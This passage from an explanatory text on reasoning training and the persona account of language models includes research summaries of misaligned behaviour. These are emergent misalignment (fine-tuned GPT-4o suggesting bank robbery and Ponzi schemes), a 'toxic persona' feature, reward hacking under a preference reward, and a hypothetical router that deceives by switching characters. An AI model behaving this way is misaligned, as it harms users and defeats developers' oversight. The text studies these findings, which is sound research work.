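| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
| Fresh copy after rewritten solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
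| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

The second row shows a different model from R1-Zero, trained on a few thousand solutions and with no reinforcement learning of its own, so the drop there doesn't mean that R1-Zero lost ability. The later stages made up the difference on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad, where the final model scored 9 points below R1-Zero. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute that whole gap to readability.

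A separate experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same, and its coding scores fell slightly. The drop in coding scores confirms that readability and correct answers were separate goals.

R1-Zero usually writes "we" or avoids the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek-R1's friendly, thoughtful voice comes largely from the rewriting. Its developers attribute the voice to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and warn that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

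### Whether the training adds ability

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't. It's also possible that the base model could already solve them once in a while, and that training only made it do so reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a chance p of success on each attempt solves the problem within k attempts with probability

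pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent. A model that scores very poorly with one attempt may therefore score very well with 256.

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it has a 90 percent chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt has risen from 2 to 45 percent, but its average chance of solving one at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from about 99 to 50 percent. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows results for one model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

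| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model didn't.

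A model with hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

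Yue and colleagues have stronger evidence that training fails to widen the range of solvable problems than that it narrows the range. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on the competition problems, three of the trained models scored at or slightly above the base model with 256 attempts, and the clear loss appeared in the longer run.

Training gets most of its signal from problems that the model can already sometimes solve, which helps explain the result. If the model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28 percent chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, about one group in 600 includes a success. All the other groups contain only failures, so every advantage in them is zero.

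But a student who gets a problem right once in 50 tries, and doesn't know which try was right, can't solve it in the ordinary sense. Human-level reasoning is judged by results, and making a rare success dependable improves the results a great deal. If a reliable checker is available, as with a program and its tests, the base model's one success is useful too, although the other attempts also use compute. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Saying that an ability is "already in the base model" is therefore meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts.

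### Longer training, ordered problems and borrowed tokens

Some researchers reply that the training in such studies was too short or poorly organised. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. The run in the table above lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result.

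*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling which problems a model trains on, and when, can enable it to solve problems that its base model can't. The paper also sets a fair test for such claims. Training has extended the model's abilities if it can now solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts. If only the single-attempt score rises, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions that the base model could already produce.

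Newer evidence shows that training on checked answers can raise accuracy by changing only a small share of a model's choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a base model with 4 billion parameters and a version trained this way. The training had raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers let the base model write, but used the trained model's top-ranked next token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This replaced only about 4 percent of the tokens but produced about 90 percent of the full gain, raising accuracy to 18.4 percent.

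The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same had a surprisingly large effect, raising its accuracy to 13.2 percent. The base model often started calculating immediately, so the new opening may have led it to solve problems more carefully. The later replacements contributed more. Most were ordinary changes of wording, but some turned a conclusion into a check, such as "Wait" after a total, followed by a question about whether something had been counted twice.

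The trained model used "Wait" nearly six times per answer and the base model almost never did, so the researchers tried inserting the word by rule. Accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. A forced "Wait" can interrupt a solution that was going well, and it doesn't show the model where a mistake is. The trained model seems to have learned more than to write like someone who checks; it seems to have learned when a check is useful.

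Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training had simply made likely answers more likely, as a low temperature does. They used a sampling method that favours whole answers that are already likely under the base model. On an easier set of problems, this recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain for three pairs of models, but on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. The method also left more of the long answers unfinished, so the AIME result may partly reflect a weakness of the sampler.

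With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 percent of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5 percent, which was clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the base model alone could be chance. The trained model's choices can evidently be useful in solutions that it would seldom write by itself. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

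For small models and fairly short training, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make the model more likely to make good choices that the base model made only rarely. Assuming the same of the largest systems would be risky, because they have had far more training and outsiders usually can't test their base models.

### Copying long reasoning traces

A model can also learn to reason from another model's chains of thought, which is called distillation. A stronger teacher model writes long solutions, and the student trains on them by next-token prediction. The fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base in the earlier table, for example, reached 59 percent on AIME after training on a few thousand rewritten solutions. R1-Zero, trained from the same base, had started at 15.6 percent.

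Even fewer examples can help. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 of 59,000 reasoning samples, with traces taken from Google's Gemini. A later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on all 59,000 samples gave little improvement over the chosen 1,000. It also describes the hypothesis that such data mainly bring out reasoning a model already has. That would fit its finding that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long traces, since they probably have less reasoning to bring out.

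The s1 project became known for adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to end its answer, which made it continue. The model's accuracy rose with the length of its answers. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of that rise to the method's length limit, which cut answers off at a maximum length, rather than to the extra thinking. Cutting answers short lowers accuracy and raising the limit restores it, so accuracy can rise with length without ever exceeding what the model would have achieved without either intervention.

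In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the structure of a long trace, including its reflection, backtracking and self-checking, was critical to what student models learned, while the content of individual steps mattered little. Students still improved when trained on wrong solutions, or on solutions with typical reasoning words removed.

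This helps explain why the small models that copied ChatGPT in 2023 gained its style and little else. An ordinary answer shows only the result, so a model trained on it can copy the tone and layout without learning how to find the result. Much of a long reasoning trace consists of steps the writer takes to solve the problem, such as testing a total and going back when it fails, so a model that learns to write these steps also learns a way to solve problems.

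Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, made a model outperform its base model at every number of attempts they tested. This is evidence against the idea that training on traces only brings out existing ability. The amount of data may explain the difference, since DeepSeek's distilled models trained on 800,000 examples and s1 on 1,000. A thousand examples can hardly teach much new mathematics, but they may be enough to change how a capable model approaches a problem.

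### Rewarding what people prefer

Developers usually train models on human preferences for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, where no program can check whether the response is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, people's judgements of responses are subjective, while a mathematics problem can have an answer that a program can verify.

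DeepSeek-R1's final round of training raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 percent but its AIME accuracy by less than 2 points. Language models rather than people provided the judgments in both training and testing. DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons used to train the reward model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval. But the model also did well with human judges. In January 2025 it shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous responses, in a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and tone.

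The developers used the preference reward only for the last 400 steps because, in an earlier experiment, the reward had kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse. The model had learned to raise its reward without improving its work.

In preference training, a judge chooses the better of two responses, usually both from a model, so the reward doesn't measure likeness to human writing either. Suppose people answer a certain question with a bulleted list one time in ten, and judges prefer the list in 55 percent of comparisons. The reward model will then tend to score lists slightly higher. Because training keeps favouring whatever scores higher, lists may end up in nearly every answer. Training can amplify preferences for politeness, completeness or a confident tone in the same way.

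Training of this kind can make a model's text clearer and more helpful than what most people write, and also easier to recognise as a chatbot's. It probably contributed to ChatGPT's steady use of lists and its authoritative tone. Developers can also make a model's text sound more like a person's, as DeepSeek did when it gave R1 a conversational first-person voice.

### Results on very hard mathematics

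FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In later tests that it ran itself, Epoch AI reported 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

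OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent. QbitAI puts it at 97.6 percent and reports that Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning it is now so easy that it no longer separates the best systems.

The last figure comes from a corrected set of problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These changes can't explain the whole rise, because even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 19 only because of errors in them, it would have scored around 70 percent on the corrected set.

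OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the hidden problems and 25 percent of the ones OpenAI could see, though the difference could be chance. Astra must have solved nearly all of the hidden problems to score 97.6 percent overall, so OpenAI's access is a poor explanation for Astra's result if those problems stayed hidden. The share of the improvement that came from training on checked answers is unknown. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

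Every Tier 4 problem had a known answer, but Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician, chose them from a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, whether or not it reads like a mathematician's.

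Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems a budget of $300 per Erdős problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, a score of 3 percent. This score and the 97.6 percent on Tier 4 have different human baselines. Tier 4 compares a system with specialists who have already worked out the answers, while the mathematicians who had tried the Erdős problems before August 2026 would all have scored zero.

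## How a model takes on a character

A base model that can solve the kettle-and-mug puzzle should still give the wrong answer, £3, more often when continuing a forum page, where most people give that answer, than when continuing a textbook. A model's answer therefore depends on who seems to be writing as well as on what it can work out.

### Weighing up the possible speakers

The context is all the text that the model has received or written so far. Spelling, layout, tone and earlier mistakes make some speakers more probable than others, and the prediction for the next token is a weighted mixture of what each of them would write:

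P(next token | context) = Σ P(speaker | context) × P(next token | speaker, context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the possible speakers. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment to known information conditioning. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(speaker | context) ∝ P(speaker) × P(context | speaker)

A speaker gets a large weight by being common to begin with and by being likely to have written the text so far.

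Suppose one unnamed person is answering a series of questions, and only two kinds of person are possible. A careful expert gets 95 percent of the questions right and a careless poster gets 40 percent right. Before any answers appear, the other clues make the expert 70 percent likely. The chance that the first answer is correct is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785

or 78.5 percent. If the first answer turns out to be wrong, the poster becomes much more likely, because the poster makes mistakes 60 percent of the time and the expert only 5 percent. The poster's new weight is

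(0.3 × 0.60) / (0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.84

and the chance that the next answer is correct falls to 49 percent.

| Answers so far | Weight of the expert | Weight of the poster | Chance the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 78.5% |
| One correct | 0.85 | 0.15 | 87% |
| One wrong | 0.16 | 0.84 | 49% |
| Two wrong | 0.02 | 0.98 | 41% |

The model's ability is the same in every row. It can still produce the expert's answers, and three consecutive correct answers would more than undo the effect of one mistake. A tester who leaves old mistakes in the transcript could easily underestimate the model.

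A low temperature can hide this shift. Even at 49 percent, a model at a temperature near zero will choose the correct reply, unless careless posters all make the same mistake.

The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real network needn't contain a list of speakers, but there is evidence that models do something similar. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports an experiment using text that a model had written in some role. Researchers measured how improbable each token was for the same model when it expected the Assistant, the persona that chatbots present to users, to be speaking. The tokens were very surprising at first and became less so as the text continued, as the formula predicts when evidence for a different speaker builds up.

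### Four accounts of who is speaking

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that predicting the next word can lead a model to infer properties of the agent who probably produced the context, including beliefs and goals. The paper replies to sceptics who have argued that a language model can't learn about people's goals because it sees only their text. The model's representation of the agent then affects what it writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they say. Andreas limits the claim to this narrow sense and describes the models of the time as error-prone.

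*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, emphasizes the difference between a language model and its characters. It compares the model to a simulator that can run any number of characters, or "simulacra". Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds take up this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) and compare a chatbot to an improvising performer, since no script fixes its character in advance.

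Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot that has only the visible conversation to work with can keep its answers consistent without choosing an object, then name one at the end that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. They say that the possible objects exist "in superposition", and that the chatbot's possible characters do too. A model can avoid this by writing the object down in hidden notes, so an assistant with a private chain of thought may commit to one.

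They argue that the simulator itself has no beliefs, goals or agency. A rude or threatening reply shows that the model can produce an unpleasant character, not that it has a true self behind the polite one. They also note that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters less when the model's text can be used to send emails.

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly concerned with base models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, apply the same idea to post-training and do not claim it is original. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the model learns to give a certain reply, it puts more weight on the kinds of character who would give that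 reply.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that post-training makes the Assistant the usual speaker in every conversation, so it is no longer one passing role among many, as in the earlier picture. The accounts also differ on how to use psychological language. Shanahan and colleagues use the idea of role-play to keep people from taking a chatbot's apparent feelings literally. Marks and colleagues also distinguish the character from the model, but they recommend reasoning about the Assistant's preferences and motives much as a reader reasons about a character in a novel, because the model needs some representation of those traits to write the character's lines.

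This account explains some odd results. A model trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds may state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In each case, the training examples did not include the second behavior, but a person who showed the first would be more likely than average to show the second.

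Such results are easy to explain afterwards. If the model had stayed friendly after learning to write insecure code, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. The opposite result would have been harder to explain for the bird names, or for a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training examples contain the same insecure code but the user explicitly asks for it. A model trained this way doesn't become broadly malicious. The code is the same in both cases, but the request changes what it suggests about the person who wrote it.

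### Characters inside the network

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in which the points move when the character changes. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of such a direction to its activations as it writes. If the text changes as expected, the direction probably helps produce the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

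A persona vector is a direction for one trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the calculation as a difference between two averages:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector brings out the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Instructions, examples in the context and further training all moved the model along these vectors, which supports the idea that training and context select characters in a similar way.

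To map whole characters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, to play 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. After another model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

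In all three models, the characters varied most along a direction running from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary voice was at the far professional end of this direction, but far from the extremes of the other main directions. The researchers then subtracted the average of the role-playing activations from the average for the ordinary voice. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, closely matched the first direction.

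Steering along this axis changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code.

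The researchers used the axis to steer base models to find out whether post-training had created it. When completing sentences that began "My job is to", the steered models wrote more often about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less often about religious callings. So the Assistant seems to have developed from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, and to have acquired other traits later, such as being an AI.

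Post-training doesn't hold the model firmly in this position. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. An ideal predictor would weigh the whole conversation, so the models may be giving the latest message too much weight. But the latest message also reflects what came before it, so this result doesn't establish whether they are.

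Character is evidently an important part of what these networks represent, but all the directions for roles together accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably concerns the subject and grammar of the response.

### The "toxic persona" feature

The effect of training on insecure code is called emergent misalignment because bad behaviour in one narrow task spreads to unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on 6,000 incorrect answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

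Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, to compare the model's activations before and after this training. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers interpret a feature by finding the texts in which it is most active. Of 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues steered the model with about 1,000 that had become more active, and kept the 10 with the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour.

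The most powerful feature was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their bad behaviour. In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Its chains of thought sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". A reward is only a number, with no example of a villain in it, which suggests the model was drawing on a character it had already learned.

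Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. As with the careless poster in the earlier example, the change of character made the model's answers less accurate without removing its knowledge. The misaligned copies also recovered quickly. After 35 short training steps on secure code, a copy that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, though some bad behaviours remained to some degree on a broader set of tests.

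In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four open models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the source of such features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. There is similar evidence for emotions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotion as accurately in the activations of base models as in those of post-trained models.

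All this makes it likely that post-training reuses characters from human text. But Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers will tend to find the reused features and miss the new ones.

### When a character makes a mistake

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to the author of a novel, and the Assistant to a character in it, to separate three explanations for an assistant's errors. Suppose the character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or the author may believe it. The number may also have nothing to do with the character, for instance if the author is hiding a coded message in the book's digits.

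Some models that are otherwise good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The explanations predict different results if a tester varies the speaker:

| Explanation | What happened | What a tester should find |
|---|---|---|
| The author intended the error | The model can compare the numbers, but a wrong answer fits the speaker | The error disappears when the speaker is a mathematics teacher |
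| The author didn't know better | The model compares the numbers incorrectly | The error remains when the speaker is a mathematics teacher |
| The text has another purpose | The answer serves some end unrelated to the speaker | The error depends on that end, and not on the speaker or the difficulty |

Only the last would be evidence against the persona account. Marks and colleagues think most strange errors come from the limits of the underlying model. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" probably has no access to the right number, whichever character it is playing.

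A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 may be able to compare decimals but be applying a rule from a different kind of document. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9. If so, the model would have misjudged the context rather than the arithmetic, and its mistake would be weak evidence about its competence. The error should also become rarer when the question is about 9.11 metres and 9.9 metres.

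A character can be sincere and wrong because the model's information is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Asked who the world champions are, it answers France. The model is playing someone honest and knowledgeable as of 2018. *R$^2$A* (2026) makes a related distinction between selecting a persona and realising it in behaviour, so a model can select the right character and still play it badly. A character can't have knowledge that the model lacks, though in tests characters often know more than they should.

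Some errors don't fit any plausible character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its chain of thought, began its reply by denying it, and then apologised and confirmed it again. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor with contradictory stage directions. They suggest that the model portrays the Assistant both as someone who says "no" to simple arithmetic questions and as someone who knows the answer. That may be right, but the explanation needs a test, because any implausible response could be attributed to a bad performance. If the model has a habit of saying "no", for example, the contradiction should disappear when the question doesn't call for a yes or no.

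### Whether the persona explains everything

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The other is the "operating system" view, in which the model only runs the simulation and every goal belongs to a character in it. If the operating system view is correct, a developer who fully understood the Assistant could predict whatever the system does on purpose.

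The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to change character whenever a user loses interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of the characters cared about it. A router could also deceive people without any character telling a lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob, who doesn't know about them.

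The main argument for the persona account is that reusing characters is easy. A base model can already write as helpful, knowledgeable people do, and most post-training trains it to produce text that such people could have written. But networks can also learn to pursue goals without drawing on human characters. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have reached superhuman levels at chess and Go without any human games. More post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn to pursue goals in a similar way. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the persona account becoming less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they say this is an impression and expect that it could change.

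Direct observations are mixed. Outside the chat format, post-trained models often behave like base models. For example, given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with computer code, as if the sentence had come from a file. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model always pursues goals of its own.

A coin-flip experiment gave a different result. A user's message proposes that heads will mean a harmless probability problem and tails will mean a program for poisoning a city's water, and it breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers when it speaks as the Assistant, while its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The model was completing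 the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. The preference may belong to the model itself, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's other characters, or the model may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. The experiment rules out the idea that a post-trained model is just a base model playing one extra part, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

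*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, soon argued that the persona account, though roughly true of present models, is unlikely to stay true. A base model's training data includes descriptions of helpful people but not of any real superintelligence, so further reinforcement learning would have to extend the Assistant's character well beyond any example. The post argues that the resulting character might not share the values people would have reached by growing wiser themselves. One reply was that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. Another was that models would become superintelligent gradually, so traits strengthened by training along the way would probably last.

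The post also argues that much of a long chain of thought has nothing to do with character. A model proposes an answer, writes "wait", proposes another and picks the better one. The persona can affect which answers the model proposes and picks, but the procedure could be the same for a kind character and a cruel one. This fits the finding of Zhang, Lu and colleagues that training on checked answers taught a model when a check is useful, which is a skill rather than a personality trait.

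An experiment by Lu and colleagues offers some support for separating the two. They prevented a model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant's usual position on the axis. When prompts assigned the model a dangerous persona, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, or roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions barely changed, so holding the model in character hardly reduced its ability. The experiment didn't test whether the model would have scored as well playing a ghost or a pirate, and the errors that Wang and colleagues produced with the sarcasm feature suggest that it would do worse as some characters.

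## Playing someone who knows less, or more, than the model

An actor who reads fluently can play a child who stumbles over long words. To take a reading test as that child, she would also have to know which questions the child would get wrong and what answers the child would give. A language model has the same difficulty when its character knows less than it does. When the character knows more, the model can imitate an expert's manner but may lack the expert's knowledge.

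### A reading test for ten-year-olds

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils read short texts and answered questions that a computer could mark, most of them multiple-choice or true-or-false. The researchers gave the models the same material and told each one to answer as a typical fifth-grade student would, adding that the student might not always be right.

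The pupils used for comparison answered 69 percent of the questions correctly on average, and their scores varied widely. The models averaged between 95.6 and 98.5 percent, and almost every simulated pupil scored close to perfect. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 97.2 percent and the more capable Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 98.5 percent, so the model that reads better imitated the pupils less realistically. Random guessing averaged 38 percent, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's. Writing the instructions in Norwegian made little difference.

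In case the instruction had been too weak, Balog and Bakken told two of the models that the pupil was a below-average reader who got only about two out of three questions right. This had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which still scored about 96 percent. Flash-Lite's average came within about 7 points of the pupils'. Flash-Lite could still read the texts, since it scored 97 percent with a different prompt, so the role had changed its performance but not its competence.

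Flash-Lite came much closer to the pupils' average than to their pattern of mistakes. The researchers ranked the questions from hardest to easiest for each group and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings for two separate groups of real pupils agreed at 0.85. Flash-Lite's ranking, when it played the weak reader, agreed with the pupils' at only 0.32. The researchers also changed correct answers from the models' ordinary role-play to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils' exactly. The agreement then fell below 0.1.

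### Random errors and a shared misconception

Subtraction shows why the right average isn't enough. Some children learning to subtract take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 52 − 38, they work out 5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 2 = 6, and write 26. The table compares a child who does this with a program that makes random errors.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Random errors |
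|---|---|---|---|
| 47 − 23 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| 86 − 51 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| 71 − 46 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 90 − 27 | 63 | 77 | 61 |

The child and the program both get two of the five problems right. But the child fails exactly the three problems that require borrowing, and a teacher who sees the answers 26, 35 and 77 can work out what to teach. The program's errors have no such explanation. If it gets each problem wrong 60 percent of the time, it will miss those three and no others on about 3.5 percent of tests (0.6³ × 0.4²). Even then, its wrong answers are unlikely to be 26, 35 and 77.

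Giving a wrong answer to 52 − 38 takes no skill, because any number except 14 is wrong. But imitating the answers of a class of children requires knowing how common each wrong method is, which problems it affects and what answers it gives. Training on checked answers teaches none of this, because it rewards only correct answers.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a simulated student's errors should follow consistently from a stated gap in knowledge, and that the student should perform at the expected level everywhere else. They describe a "competence paradox", in which a model trained to be broadly capable is asked to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. The model can't discard what it has learned, so expert knowledge continues to influence its answers. Older simulated students avoided this problem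 because researchers wrote the faulty procedures into them as explicit rules. A program with only the smaller-from-larger rule, for example, has no correct procedure for subtraction. But these programs took a lot of work to build and were hard to extend to open-ended subjects.

Taking information away from a language model has a similar effect. In another of Balog and Bakken's experiments, the model read a text and wrote down up to four facts, then answered the questions from those facts without seeing the text again. Flash-Lite's average came within about 3 points of the pupils'. This limit is real, because the model can't work out an answer that depends on a missing fact. But it's still only a rough imitation of a child, since the model picks out relevant facts and restates them accurately, while a child may misread the text or remember an irrelevant detail. The model's agreement with the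 pupils on which questions were hard remained at about 0.30.

### Predicting a student instead of pretending to be one

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested simulated students on 24 science questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They divided 7,200 real students into thirds by score. All the simulations used the same language model, and the numbers below are percentages of correct answers.

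| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22 | 39 | 61 |
| Plain role-play | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Role-play with the student's record | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| HACHIMI-II | 15 | 39 | 68 |

Plain role-play was bound to produce similar results for every group, because the model was given only the question and nothing to indicate whether the student was weak or strong. The third row is a fairer test because the model also had a profile based on the student's earlier answers, but the weakest students still came out at 78 percent.

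Role-play can also make simulated students too weak. On a mathematics test for Chinese third-graders, every simulated group scored about 50 percent, while the real groups scored between 74 and 93 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model and the prompt determine the simulated student's level, regardless of which student is being simulated.

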